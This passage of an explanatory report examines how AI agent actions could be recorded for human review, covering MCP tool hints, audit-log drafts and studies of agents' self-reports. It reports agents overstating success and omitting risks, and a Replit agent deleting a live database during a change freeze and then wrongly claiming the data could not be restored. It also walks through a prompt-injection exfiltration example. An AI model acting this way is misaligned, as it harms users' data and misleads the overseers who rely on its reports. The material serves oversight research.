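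| Data leaving the organisation | None | None, if the company runs the second server |

The administrator needs to know more than that an action is "reversible", so the report should state who can undo it, what that would take and until when it can be undone. In the example, the finance department noticed after three weeks that its June backup was gone. A holding period of 30 days would have saved the backup, but one of 14 days would not. Emptying the holding area when the period ends is a permanent deletion, so it needs its own action report.

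Moving the folders, unlike deleting them, could also expose finance's records to people outside the organisation if the second server belongs to an outside storage provider. The company can move the folders back, but if someone else has read the records, it can't undo that.

Severity is the hardest part to fill in because the harm can depend on later events. Deleting a backup, for example, does no damage until somebody needs it. A concrete consequence, such as "finance could not reconstruct its June accounts", is more useful than a severity grade because someone in finance can confirm or correct it. The report should also keep severity separate from probability. A guaranteed loss of €1,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €1 million have the same expected loss, but a small company might not survive losing €1 million.

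### Four hints about a tool

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A *server* program offers the tools, and a *client* on the agent's side passes calls to it. Since March 2025, developers have been able to attach *tool annotations* to each tool. These are a display title and four true-or-false hints about risk, which the MCP schema defines as follows.

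| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, not just add them | True | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
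| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, such as websites | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The second and third hints matter only for tools that change something. All four are optional, and the defaults are deliberately cautious. If a developer omits the hints, a client should assume that the tool can change things, destroy things, do more damage if called again and reach the outside world. Many developers omit them, so a client that follows the defaults will warn about a calculator as strongly as about a tool that erases disks.

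*MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) describes how several products use the hints. Dumbris makes software that relies on the hints, so he has an interest in their success. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs read-only tools in parallel and other tools one at a time. ChatGPT's developer mode labels tools "READ" or "WRITE". VS Code Copilot asks for confirmation before using any tool without the read-only hint. GitHub's server lets users limit it to read-only tools, but only about 17% of them do.

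None of the hints covers reach or severity, which are two of the five parts of harm scope, and `destructiveHint` is a poor guide to reversibility. Sending an email only adds something, so it isn't destructive in this sense, but nobody can reliably unsend it. Moving a file to the recycle bin removes it from its folder, but the file is easy to put back.

`idempotentHint` is also easy to misread as a sign of safety. If the agent deletes a fixed list of 412 folders, a second run does no further damage, but the first run has already deleted them all.

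### One tool, harmless and ruinous calls

A server sends its hints when it lists its tools, before the agent has decided how to use the tools. The hints therefore have to cover the most harmful possible call, even though the actual harm depends on the arguments in each call.

| Tool | A harmless call | A ruinous call |
|---|---|---|
| Run a command | List backup folders older than 90 days | Delete the same folders |
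| Query a database | Count the customers | Delete the customer table |
| Send an email | Send the user a reminder | Send the customer list to a stranger |
| Make a payment | Pay for a train ticket | Pay a forged invoice |

*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal by GitHub's Sam Morrow, would let the hints vary by call. Morrow's example is a tool called `manage_files` that can both read and delete files. Its developer has to mark it as destructive, so people see needless warnings when the agent would only read a file. Models may also avoid the tool because of its label.

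Under the proposal, the client would first send the server the tool's name and the intended arguments. If the arguments specify reading, the server would return a description with `readOnlyHint` set to true and `destructiveHint` set to false. The client could then let the agent read without prompting the user but still warn them before a deletion.

This would work well for a tool with a few fixed operations. It would be much harder for a tool that runs any command, because the server would have to work out the effect of a command like the one that deletes the backups. The answer would also come from the same server as the original hints, so a client with no reason to trust that server couldn't rely on the answer.

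### Are untrusted hints worth having?

The developers of MCP argued about trust before they adopted the hints, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the protocol, thought the hints would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what a client could do with one it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, who had drafted the annotations at Anthropic, replied that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title.

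As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint, which clients are to treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Each client decides how much weight to give a hint.

Hosmer's position is hard to fault for a client that follows the defaults. Such a client already assumes the worst about an unlabelled tool, so a hint can change its behaviour only by making the tool look safer. The developer of a malicious server could exploit this by marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. But many clients don't follow the defaults strictly. A warning might help them even if they don't know its source, because few developers have a reason to make their own tool look dangerous.

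The hints are more useful when a company runs its own servers and can hold its developers accountable for them. A client can also compare hints with other information. Dumbris suggests treating a change in a tool's hints between sessions as suspicious. But according to the March 2026 post, most clients trust any server the user has installed, so the compromise's distinction between trusted and untrusted servers often has no effect.

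The post also proposes five questions for judging any new annotation. The table applies them to a hypothetical hint that marks a tool's effects as reversible. The answers are illustrative and don't come from the post.

| Question | Answer for a reversibility hint |
|---|---|
| What would a client do differently? | It could allow a move to the recycle bin but hold a permanent deletion for approval |
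| Does the hint need trust to be useful? | Yes, because a false "reversible" could cost users their files |
| Could developers use `_meta`, a field for private additions, instead? | Yes, if one company runs both the client and the server; other clients wouldn't understand it |
| Does it help people reason about combinations of tools? | A little: another tool might be able to empty the recycle bin |
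| Is it a hint or a contract? | A contract, if a client relies on it to skip approval |

The last question matters most for oversight. If an approval rule depends on a statement being true, something has to ensure that it is. The post recommends network controls or a *sandbox* (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach) for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Proposals for better hints

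Developers have proposed hints for several of the missing parts of harm scope, but none had entered the protocol by late 2026.

| Missing information | Proposal | State |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tool handles sensitive data | `sensitiveHint`, and a broader scheme in SEP-1913 | SEP-1913 is a draft |
| Whether a tool can send data out | `egressHint` | Not adopted |
| Whether anyone can undo the effects | `reversibleHint` | Not adopted |
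| How the risk varies by call | SEP-1862 | Draft |

SEP-1913 would label the data a tool returns as well as the tool itself. As Dumbris describes it, a session's sensitivity could rise as the agent reads more data, but it could not fall. *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, trial code by kapil8811, includes labels for kinds of sensitive data, such as health or financial records, and for the severity of the outcome.

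A group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies is reviewing the proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* allows the group only to make recommendations, and the group has not yet decided whether hints should vary by call at all. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints in the July 2026 version of the specification. In November, the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals still included none of the proposals under review.

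The next version is due on 30 March 2027. The roadmap in Model Context Protocol (2026) doesn't list risk hints as a priority, and proposals outside its priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard. A company that wants its agents to report reversibility will probably have to define its own field for now.

### Harm that comes from a combination of tools

Tools that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. The blogger Simon Willison coined the term *lethal trifecta* for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world, which lets an attacker steal data.

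The attack works because language models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. Hiding instructions in such text is called *prompt injection*. The March 2026 post mentions a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent had one tool that read the calendar and another that ran code on the user's computer, and these two tools were enough for an attack.

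Suppose the file-server agent opens some files to check whether anyone still needs them. One of them, a note from a supplier, contains a hidden instruction to add the company's account numbers to a web address and open that address.

| Step | Has the session read private data? | Has it read untrusted content? | Can this step send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open finance's accounts | Yes | No | No |
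| Open the supplier's note | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open the web address | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last step, the attacker receives the account numbers as soon as the agent requests the page. A reviewer who saw only this call and the tool's hints could easily approve it. The call looks like ordinary browsing, and a developer might mark the browsing tool as read-only because it changes nothing on the user's side.

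An action report should therefore include the state of the whole session. The runtime can derive all three columns of the table if it has a list of which sources are private, which are untrusted, and which tools can send data out. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the runtime can block any step that could send data out, or refer it to a person. This limits what an attacker can gain from hidden instructions, though it doesn't make the model better at resisting them.

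The current hints only partly support this. None of them marks private data, and `openWorldHint` doesn't distinguish reading a web page from sending a file to a stranger. The three abilities also describe only one kind of harm, and an agent can cause other kinds with a single tool, for example by deleting 412 backups.

### Predictions and evidence

An agent can predict what harm an action might do, but a reviewer can often get better evidence before the action runs. In a *dry run*, a program reports what it would change without changing anything. The runtime counted the 412 folders this way.

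| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prediction | Any kind of harm, including what a loss would mean to finance | Whatever the agent has overlooked |
| A dry run | Which folders the command selects now | Whether the selection rule is right, and what it will select later |
| A list of affected items | The owner and backup date of each folder | Why someone might still need a folder |
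| A tested backup | Whether the company can restore the folders, and how long it takes | Damage to copies that nobody tested |

Some actions have effects that a dry run cannot show. For example, the runtime can show the recipients and text of an email before the agent sends it, but not what the recipients will do with it.

A list of what an action will affect lets people notice things the agent missed. The March 2026 post describes a client that shows the user which files an agent is about to delete. An administrator who has two minutes to check 412 folders will read only the top of the list, so the runtime should put the exceptions there, such as folders whose modification date doesn't match the backup program's records, or folders that hold a department's last remaining backup.

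A backup is good evidence that an action can be reversed only if someone has restored data from it. If restoring takes a long time, the company may test only a sample. Suppose it has copied all 412 folders to another server and 21 of the copies are damaged. If it restores 20 copies chosen at random, it has about a one-in-three chance of finding no damaged ones. It would have to restore 54 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one damaged copy. Even a backup that restores correctly cannot reverse a leak.

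The agent's prediction is still useful for harm that no program can measure, such as the effect of a lost record on a court case. But a company should check how accurate its agent's predictions are before relying on them. In the confidence experiments, researchers asked agents whether they would succeed, not what damage they might do, so the error rates don't apply to predictions of harm.

Overall accuracy would be a misleading test of an agent's warnings, as it is for human reviewers, and more so because serious damage is rare. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions would cause serious damage. The agent correctly warns about 9 of them, but also warns about 50 harmless ones. It is right about 949 actions, or 95%, while a useless agent that never gave a warning would be right about 990, or 99%. However, only 9 of the first agent's 59 warnings are correct, so a reviewer may stop reading them.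 A company should therefore measure separately how many harmful actions the agent misses and how many of its warnings are false.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent reportedly misjudged whether its own action could be reversed. Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was testing an agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable.

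The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's *rollback* feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, couldn't restore the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the agent also claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He then discovered that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean he started the rollback himself. The account of the agent's false claim comes from Lemkin, who couldn't tell whether the agent had made the claim up or didn't know what the feature could do.

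This mistake made the damage look worse than it was and could have led Lemkin to give up on data he could still recover. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous before an action, because a reviewer might approve a deletion in the false belief that it can be rolled back.

Documentation might not have settled whether a rollback could restore the data either. The Stack quotes a description that says the rollback feature covers database changes, but it refers to the "development environment", and the lost data were in production. The reliable way to find out was to try a rollback, which Replit or Lemkin could have done on a copy before the agent started work.

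Tom's Hardware reports that the agent, when asked to rate its behaviour, gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. That score doesn't help someone who wants the data back, because it doesn't separate the size of the loss from whether anyone can reverse it. If the agent still wrongly believed the data were gone, the score also reflected that error.

Masad announced better rollback systems, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation reduces the damage a mistake can do even when the agent misjudges the harm, because an agent working on a test copy can't delete the live database.

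## What would a standard record of an action contain?

A standard record would include an action's goal, phase, constraints, confidence and harm scope, and would mark each entry as declared or derived. None of the four designs below covers all five, but they solve related problems, such as fixing an agent's explanation before it acts, exposing later changes to a log and tracing a mistake through several agents.

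Three of the designs are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. All three are individual drafts that the IETF has not endorsed. Two are marked "Intended status: Standards Track", which means only that their authors hope they will become standards.

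### A declaration before each action

The Intent Declaration Primitive, in Sato's version of 30 June 2026, requires an agent to include a declaration explaining each action in the same call that requests it. The runtime rejects any request without one. These are the declaration's main fields.

| Field | What the agent enters |
|---|---|
| Requested action | The name of an action that the company's policy recognises |
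| Goal | Up to 500 characters |
| Basis of reasoning | One of six types, with up to 1,000 characters of explanation |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 for how sure the agent is that the action is appropriate |
| Urgency of human judgement | None, recommended or required |

The six types of reasoning are following a rule, inferring something from context, following an instruction, reducing uncertainty, moving a larger mission to its next stage, and trying again after a refusal or failure. An agent that tries again must explain what has changed since the last attempt.

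An agent has to pick one type, which can hide part of its reasoning. The manager told the file-server agent to delete old backups, so "instruction" would be correct, but the agent itself decided to judge age by modification date. The confidence field is vague because "appropriate" could mean that the agent has the right folders, that it has permission, or both.

The runtime then handles the request in five steps:

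1. It checks that the declaration is complete and new, and that it matches the agent's credential and the object the agent wants to change.
2. It signs the declaration and writes it to the log.
3. It applies the company's policy, which can take the agent's confidence and type of reasoning into account. If the agent has marked human judgement as required, the action waits for a person even when the policy allows it.
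4. It carries out or refuses the action and logs the result.
5. After an action, it compares what the agent requested with what happened.

Because the runtime logs the declaration before deciding, an agent can't invent a better reason after seeing the result. It can still give a false reason at the start, and Sato accepts that declaring an intent doesn't prove the agent has it.

In step 5, the runtime checks only whether the requested action and the action it carried out have the same name. It does not check the goal, the reasoning or the confidence. On the file server, both names might be "delete backups", so they would match even if the command had destroyed last night's backup. A mismatch would more likely point to a software fault or to someone interfering with the request. In Sato's version of 10 June, a mismatch stopped the session until a person dealt with it, but in the later version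 it only raises a warning.

The later version also has a test for overconfidence. Over a window of at least ten declarations, the runtime divides the number of requests it refused or passed to a person by the number with a confidence of 0.8 or more, and logs a warning if the result is above 0.4. The test measures only how well the agent predicts the policy's decisions, so an agent that had permission to delete folders and confidently deleted the wrong ones would not trigger the warning.

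The formula can also penalise an agent for correctly predicting which requests the runtime will allow. Suppose an agent makes ten requests with a confidence of 0.9, all of which the runtime allows, and five with a confidence of 0.3, all of which it refuses. The agent's confidence scores perfectly separate the allowed requests from the refused ones, but 5 divided by 10 is 0.5, so the agent gets a warning. Sato explains the threshold as the share of *high-confidence* requests that the runtime refused or escalated, and a corrected formula would count only those refusals and escalations.

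When the runtime refuses an action, it has to return the reason and the parts of the declaration that would have to change for the policy to allow the action. In one of Sato's examples, the agent learns that it needs a confidence of 0.75 or above, and its easiest response is to enter a higher number. The example seems to be a mistake, because the draft's security rules prohibit revealing such thresholds. It would be safer to tell the agent which fact it has to establish, such as the date of each backup.

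Neither June version has a field for harm scope. The urgency field comes closest, but it records only the agent's opinion that a person should look, not what could go wrong. A company could describe the harm in a general field for extra data. But the runtime doesn't have to make that field available to the policy, so a rule such as "ask before any deletion that nobody can undo" couldn't rely on it.

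### A chain of records

A log is weak evidence if someone can edit it undetected. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that makes such edits visible. The 19 August version has twelve required fields.

| Purpose | Required fields |
|---|---|
| Identify the record | Record identifier, time, session identifier |
| Identify the agent | Agent identifier, software version, trust level |
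| Describe the event | Type of action, details, outcome |
| Place the record in the log | Identifier of the previous record, hash of the previous record, record phase |

Two fields are easy to misread. The *trust level* indicates how thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity, not how well the agent works. The *record phase* shows whether the record was written before, during or after the action. It doesn't show what stage the task had reached.

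A *hash* is a short string that a program calculates from some data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different string. Each record contains the hash of the record before it:

prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS puts the previous record into a standard form, so two programs get the same result even if they store its fields in different orders. SHA-256 then turns that form into a hash, written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

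Suppose record 61 gives the outcome of the deletion as "success", and someone later changes this to "denied" to hide the deletion. The hash of record 61 no longer matches the hash stored in record 62, so an auditor can see that somebody altered the log. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate the hash in record 62, then in record 63, and so on to the end. Someone who controls the whole log could do that, so Sharif recommends storing one hash for the whole session in a separate system.

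The chain protects a record only after it is written and doesn't correct false entries, so it matters who writes the records and when. An agent may keep its own log if no outside authority has confirmed its identity. For other agents, Sharif recommends that a separate program keep the log. The log must contain a refusal before the action could have run, because a later entry doesn't show that anything stopped the action. In systems that EU law classes as high-risk, every action that changes something outside the agent needs one record of the authorisation and another of the result.

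The format's biggest weakness for reviewers is that it stores hashes in place of content to protect privacy. The record of a tool call contains the tool's name and a hash of its arguments, so an auditor of the file-server deletion would learn that the agent ran a command, but not which one. If the company has kept the command elsewhere, the hash can confirm that the copy is genuine. If it hasn't, nobody can work out the command from the hash. The format also has no field for the goal.

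### Separate records from the user, the agent and the service

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, draft of 7 September 2026) proposes that each party record its own part in a task, so that an auditor doesn't have to depend on the agent's account. The user's software records instructions and approvals, the agent records its actions and what it delegates, and the outside service records the request it received. Other records track changes in what the agent is allowed to do. A shared *trace identifier* links all the records for one task, and each record also identifies the record it follows from.

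The draft gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user has to find out which of the three agents made the mistake. The draft doesn't show how to do this, but its record types suggest how an auditor could. The details in this table are invented.

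| Record | Written by | Content | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user's software | "Book me a cheap flight to Lisbon" | None |
| B | The user's agent | The agency may book one economy ticket for up to €250 | A |
| C | The agency's agent | The airline may issue one ticket in any class | B |
| D | The airline's booking service | Issued a business-class ticket for €1,900, no cancellation | C |

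The auditor collects every record with the same trace identifier, starts at the ticket and works backwards. The limit to economy class is in record B but missing from record C, so the agency's agent dropped it. If the limit had been missing from record B, the user's agent would be at fault. If record C had still contained it, the auditor would investigate the airline. If a record showed that the user had approved business class, none of the three agents would be at fault for choosing it.

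This works only if the delegation records contain the actual limits. The sample in the draft lists a general permission to send email and an expiry time. A flight record containing only "may book flights" would look the same before and after the agency dropped the economy limit. In that case, a record of the conversation between the two agents would help, and the draft also allows for one.

The parties also have to keep honest records. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all conspire. It can handle a single gap, though. If the agency kept no records, the auditor could still find that the limit had disappeared by comparing what the user's agent sent with what the airline received.

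The architecture is for investigations after the event, so it wouldn't pause an action for approval. It is also less complete than the other two drafts, because its field names are placeholders and the exact formats are listed as possible future work.

### What monitoring software records today

Many companies monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for measurements. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists what a span should contain when a program creates or calls an agent, including the agent's name and version, the model, the number of tokens the model read and wrote, and the type of any error. The software records the text of messages only if the operator asks for it.

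An engineer can use these spans to find out why an agent was slow, expensive or broken. The spans don't have a field for any of the five items in an action report. If the operator records messages, the manager's instruction will be in the text, but a program would have to search for it.

The conventions are still in "Development" status and change often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes for AI systems in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including details of tool calls and a way to record calls made through the Model Context Protocol. None of these changes adds a goal, a confidence figure or a description of possible harm.

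### How much of an action report each design holds

The table shows which of the five items each design holds, and whether the value is declared or derived.

| Item | Sato | Sharif | Kühlewind and Birkholz | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Required text (declared) | None; a hash of the task when an agent delegates it | The user's instruction (derived) | None, except in optional message text |
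| Phase | Partly, in an optional label such as "diagnostic" (declared) | None | None | None |
| Constraints | A link to the agent's credential, which the runtime checks (derived) | Optional list when an agent delegates (declared) | Permissions and expiry times (derived from credentials); limits on a subagent (declared) | None |
| Confidence | Required number (declared) | Optional number for decisions (declared) | None | None |
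| Harm scope | None | Optional risk score from 0 to 1 (declared) | None | None |

The rows for phase and harm scope have the fewest entries. The only entry for harm scope is Sharif's risk score, a single number that doesn't separate severity from probability or show whether anyone could undo the damage. The designs cover constraints best, probably because software already needs credentials and permissions to work. But a credential covers only technical permissions, so it wouldn't include the manager's rule about the legal department's folder.

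### The file-server deletion as one record

A company could combine the useful parts of these designs and add what they lack. This record describes the proposed deletion of 412 backup folders. It leaves out two limits that the command is far from reaching, and it shortens the hash.

```
{
  "record_id": "r-61",
  "trace_id": "t-118",
  "follows": "r-60",
  "prev_hash": "9f2c...07e1",
  "time": "2026-10-09T18:00:00Z",
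  "written": "before_action",

  "derived": {
    "task": "Free space by deleting backups older than 90 days.
             Don't touch the legal department's folder.",
    "command": "log entry 61",
    "earlier_actions": "read_only",
    "limits": [
      {"limit": "older than 90 days",        "enforced_by": "agent",   "distance": "unknown"},
      {"limit": "legal folder",              "enforced_by": "agent",   "distance": "near"},
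      {"limit": "one backup per department", "enforced_by": "runtime", "distance": "near"},
      {"limit": "keep accounting records",   "enforced_by": "agent",   "distance": "unknown"}
    ],
    "harm": {
      "folders": 412, "folder_list": "list-61",
      "departments": 9, "finance_folders": 38,
      "undo": "none", "data_leaves_company": "no"
    }
  },

  "declared": {
    "interpretation": "Delete backups made more than 90 days ago; keep newer ones",
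    "subgoal": "Delete folders last modified more than 90 days ago",
    "reason": "Modification dates should match backup dates",
    "phase": "executing",
    "confidence": {
      "statement": "All 412 folders hold backups older than 90 days",
      "value": 0.9
    },
    "severity": "High if a folder holds the only copy of something",
    "doubts": [
      "Backup program's records not checked",
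      "IT manager may lack authority over finance's records"
    ]
  }
}
```

The trace identifier and the link to the previous record follow Kühlewind and Birkholz, the hash follows Sharif, and the goal and confidence that the agent submits in advance follow Sato. The harm entries, the distance to each limit and the exact statement that the confidence figure refers to are additions to what these sources propose. The administrator's decision and the result of the command belong in later records with the same trace identifier, because editing this record would break the chain of linked records.

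An auditor may need all of this, but the administrator with two minutes to spare doesn't. The approval screen could show two sentences and a link to the rest:

> The agent proposes to delete 412 backup folders from nine departments, including 38 from finance, and nobody can undo this. It is 90% sure all of them are older than 90 days, but it hasn't checked the backup program's records. It also doubts that the IT manager has authority over finance's folders.

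The facts in the first sentence come from derived fields, and the second sentence reports the agent's own statements. The runtime should build both sentences from a fixed template, because if the agent wrote them, it could replace "permanently delete" with "tidy up".

### Required fields and fixed values

A standard must specify which fields an agent may leave empty. Sharif requires none of the five items, so a company could follow that format fully and still give its reviewers almost no basis for judging an action. Sato requires a goal, a reason and a confidence figure for nearly every action. Under that rule, the file-server agent would have to justify each of 60 directory listings before it reached the one command that matters.

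Required fields also tend to be filled with placeholder values. Sato allows simpler agents to send a shorter declaration without a confidence figure, and in the 10 June version the runtime then records a confidence of 0.5. An auditor could easily mistake that for the agent's own estimate that the action was as likely to be wrong as right, so recording "unknown" would be more accurate. The same version has a better rule for policies that depend on a value the agent left out. The runtime must refuse the action, so the agent gains nothing by omitting the value.

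A sensible compromise is to require the derived fields for every action, since the runtime fills them in, and the declared fields only for actions that change something. The agent should be allowed to answer "unknown", and the policy can then specify whether a deletion may proceed with that answer.

The record above uses fixed values for fields that a program has to act on, such as the phase or whether the action can be undone, and text for the rest. A fixed value that the agent chooses is still only the agent's declaration. One of Sato's sample policies allows a payment only if the agent labels its reasoning as "instruction". An agent that wrongly believes somebody told it to pay would use that label too. But the draft also requires the agent to identify where the instruction came from, so the runtime could look up that source and refuse the payment if it finds no such instruction.

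### Storage

Disk space is a minor cost. Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each take 1,000 actions a day, and the runtime writes two 2-kilobyte records per action. The records would take up 400 megabytes a day, or about 146 gigabytes a year. At 64 kilobytes each, the largest size Sharif recommends, they would take up about 4.7 terabytes a year, which most companies of that size could still afford. Sharif recommends keeping records for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others.

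The declared fields may take more computation, because the agent has to write them. The goal and the reason in Sato's draft can take up to 1,500 characters, or roughly 375 tokens, which comes to as many as 37.5 million tokens a day for 100,000 actions. If the agent explains only the actions that change something, and those are one in 61, as on the file server, the maximum falls to about 600,000 tokens a day.

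A large log is also hard to search. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry used to record each message to and from a model as a separate event, but changed this because long conversations produced so many events that they were difficult to search and connect. Sato's design could have a similar problem. In the 10 June version, one payment that the runtime first refuses and a person then approves produces nine log entries. An auditor needs a tool that combines these entries into a single account of the payment, which is a good reason to give them a common identifier.

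### Personal data in records

A record that explains an action well often contains personal data. The record of rebooking a business trip has to identify the traveller somehow, and even a folder name such as "disciplinary cases 2026" can reveal something about the people whose files are in it.

Sato bans personal data from the goal and the reasoning. The runtime can search for obvious signs, such as email addresses and phone numbers, but Sato concedes that it may miss some personal data. The ban can also make an explanation vaguer. Replacing a name with an internal number avoids some of that vagueness, because an authorised auditor can look the number up. Sharif similarly recommends using a role or pseudonym to identify anyone who overrides an agent's action.

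A hash can reveal the original text if that text is easy to guess. Although nobody can calculate the text from the hash, someone can hash a list of guesses and see which one matches. If a record contained the hash of a department's name, and the company had nine departments, it would take at most nine guesses to find the right one. The runtime can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and storing that value separately.

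People may also have a legal right to have their data erased, but deleting a record would break the chain, because every record depends on the one before. Sharif proposes a *tombstone*, which replaces the content of a record with a note of when and why somebody deleted it. The tombstone keeps the hash of the original record, so a program that checks the chain can accept the gap. But someone could use a tombstone to delete an embarrassing record, so a company should require approval for each one from a person who has no stake in what the record contained.

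It is usually better to keep sensitive content out of the chain from the start. On the file server, the manager's message and the list of folder names could go into a separate store with restricted access, and the record would hold only a reference to and a hash of that content. The company could later erase the content without changing the chain.

The links between records can reveal information about a user even if the records leave out the content. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a shared identifier lets others connect a user's activities across services, and that the list of earlier participants travels with each request. In the flight example, the airline could learn which assistant and which agency the traveller had used. They suggest giving each service a different identifier, encrypting identifiers so that only certain auditors can read them, or replacing the list of participants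 with a meaningless code when a request leaves an organisation. With any of these, an investigation depends on someone who can still link the records, and in the dispute over the business-class ticket, the booking agency shouldn't be the only one able to do that.

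## Can an agent's report about itself be believed?

People can believe the parts of an agent's report that they or the runtime can check against a record, and should treat the rest as unverified claims. Researchers who compare agents' reports with logs find many false or unsupported statements, and models often leave out things that influenced their answers. Developers can train models to admit more of their mistakes, but this training could lose its effect if admitting a mistake stops an agent from finishing its task.

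### Four ways a report can be wrong

Suppose the file-server agent reports that all 412 folders hold old backups, but 30 of them hold recent ones. There are four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What happened on the file server | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know | It assumed that modification dates match backup dates | Nothing it read contradicts the claim, and it corrects the report once it sees the backup program's records |
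| It reconstructs a reason afterwards | It used modification dates because such commands usually do, then wrote that it had judged them reliable | The reason appears nowhere before the action, or the agent acts the same way when the reason no longer applies |
| Training rewarded it for looking successful | It learned to leave out caveats because graders gave such reports higher scores | Its errors mostly favour success, and they become more common as training against a weak grader goes on |
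| It misleads | It read a record of a recent backup and left it out | The log shows that it had the contrary fact, and its reasoning shows that it understood the fact |

An agent can mislead in this sense without a human motive such as fear of blame. The explanations also overlap, since training may cause an agent to mislead or make up a reason.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent seems to have made a false report out of ignorance. A user reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this "ensures tables exist", but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code discarded every instruction it was meant to run because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user complained.

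An agent that overstates its success more often than it understates it may be mistaken rather than dishonest, because an agent that overlooks a fault will believe it has succeeded. Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims, and 69% overstated success. But they collected claims that users had challenged, and few users complain that a task went better than the agent said, so the sample probably contains too few understatements.

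Comparing a report with what the agent wrote while working is more informative. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents expressed awareness of a security risk in 46 of 62 trials, but only 13 final reports mentioned it, so ignorance can't explain most of the omissions. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) makes the related point that researchers can measure honesty, meaning whether a model states what it believes, separately from accuracy.

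The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An agent that doesn't know about the recent backups needs access to better evidence, which rewarding it for honesty won't provide.

### Comparing reports with the work

Programmers can check an agent's description of its work unusually well, because they can compare it with the code. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, with a description for whoever decides whether to accept it. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. It scored them on whether the description was detailed enough for the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task.

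Only 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, scored badly enough to count as clear mismatches. The share ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45% of these, the agent described changes it had not made, and in 22% it left out significant changes.

Project maintainers accepted 28% of the clear mismatches and 80% of the other pull requests. This doesn't prove that they noticed the false descriptions, because some of the mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check first that the change isn't empty.

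Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate of errors. They checked the claims in 435 reports from real coding sessions against the conversation and log that preceded each report. In 162 reports, or 37%, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence.

The two studies probably differ so much because they count different things. Gong and colleagues looked for broad mismatches between a description and the code, and their score caught only 55% of these mismatches in a hand-labelled sample. Yang and colleagues counted a report if even one claim in it failed, including claims about tests and the causes of bugs. Some of the unsupported claims may also have been true.

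When users challenged an agent's claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. Logs can't settle every dispute. Yang and colleagues couldn't establish what state the work had been in for 56 of the 395 challenged claims they collected.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) provides evidence of reconstruction, drawn from 5,851 coding sessions. The agents' reports covered only a small share of what they had done. When agents followed their plans, the reports matched the work, but when they departed from their plans, the reports shifted towards what they had planned. If the file-server agent planned to compare the dates with the backup program's records and then skipped that step, its report might still mention the comparison. This pattern could arise because agents use their plans to fill gaps in their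 accounts, or because their training rewarded them for appearing to follow instructions.

Developers acknowledge the problem in their *system cards*, the documents they publish about their testing of a new model. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for false claims to have completed a task. Anthropic also states that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. The developers were testing their own products, but they have little reason to invent such faults.

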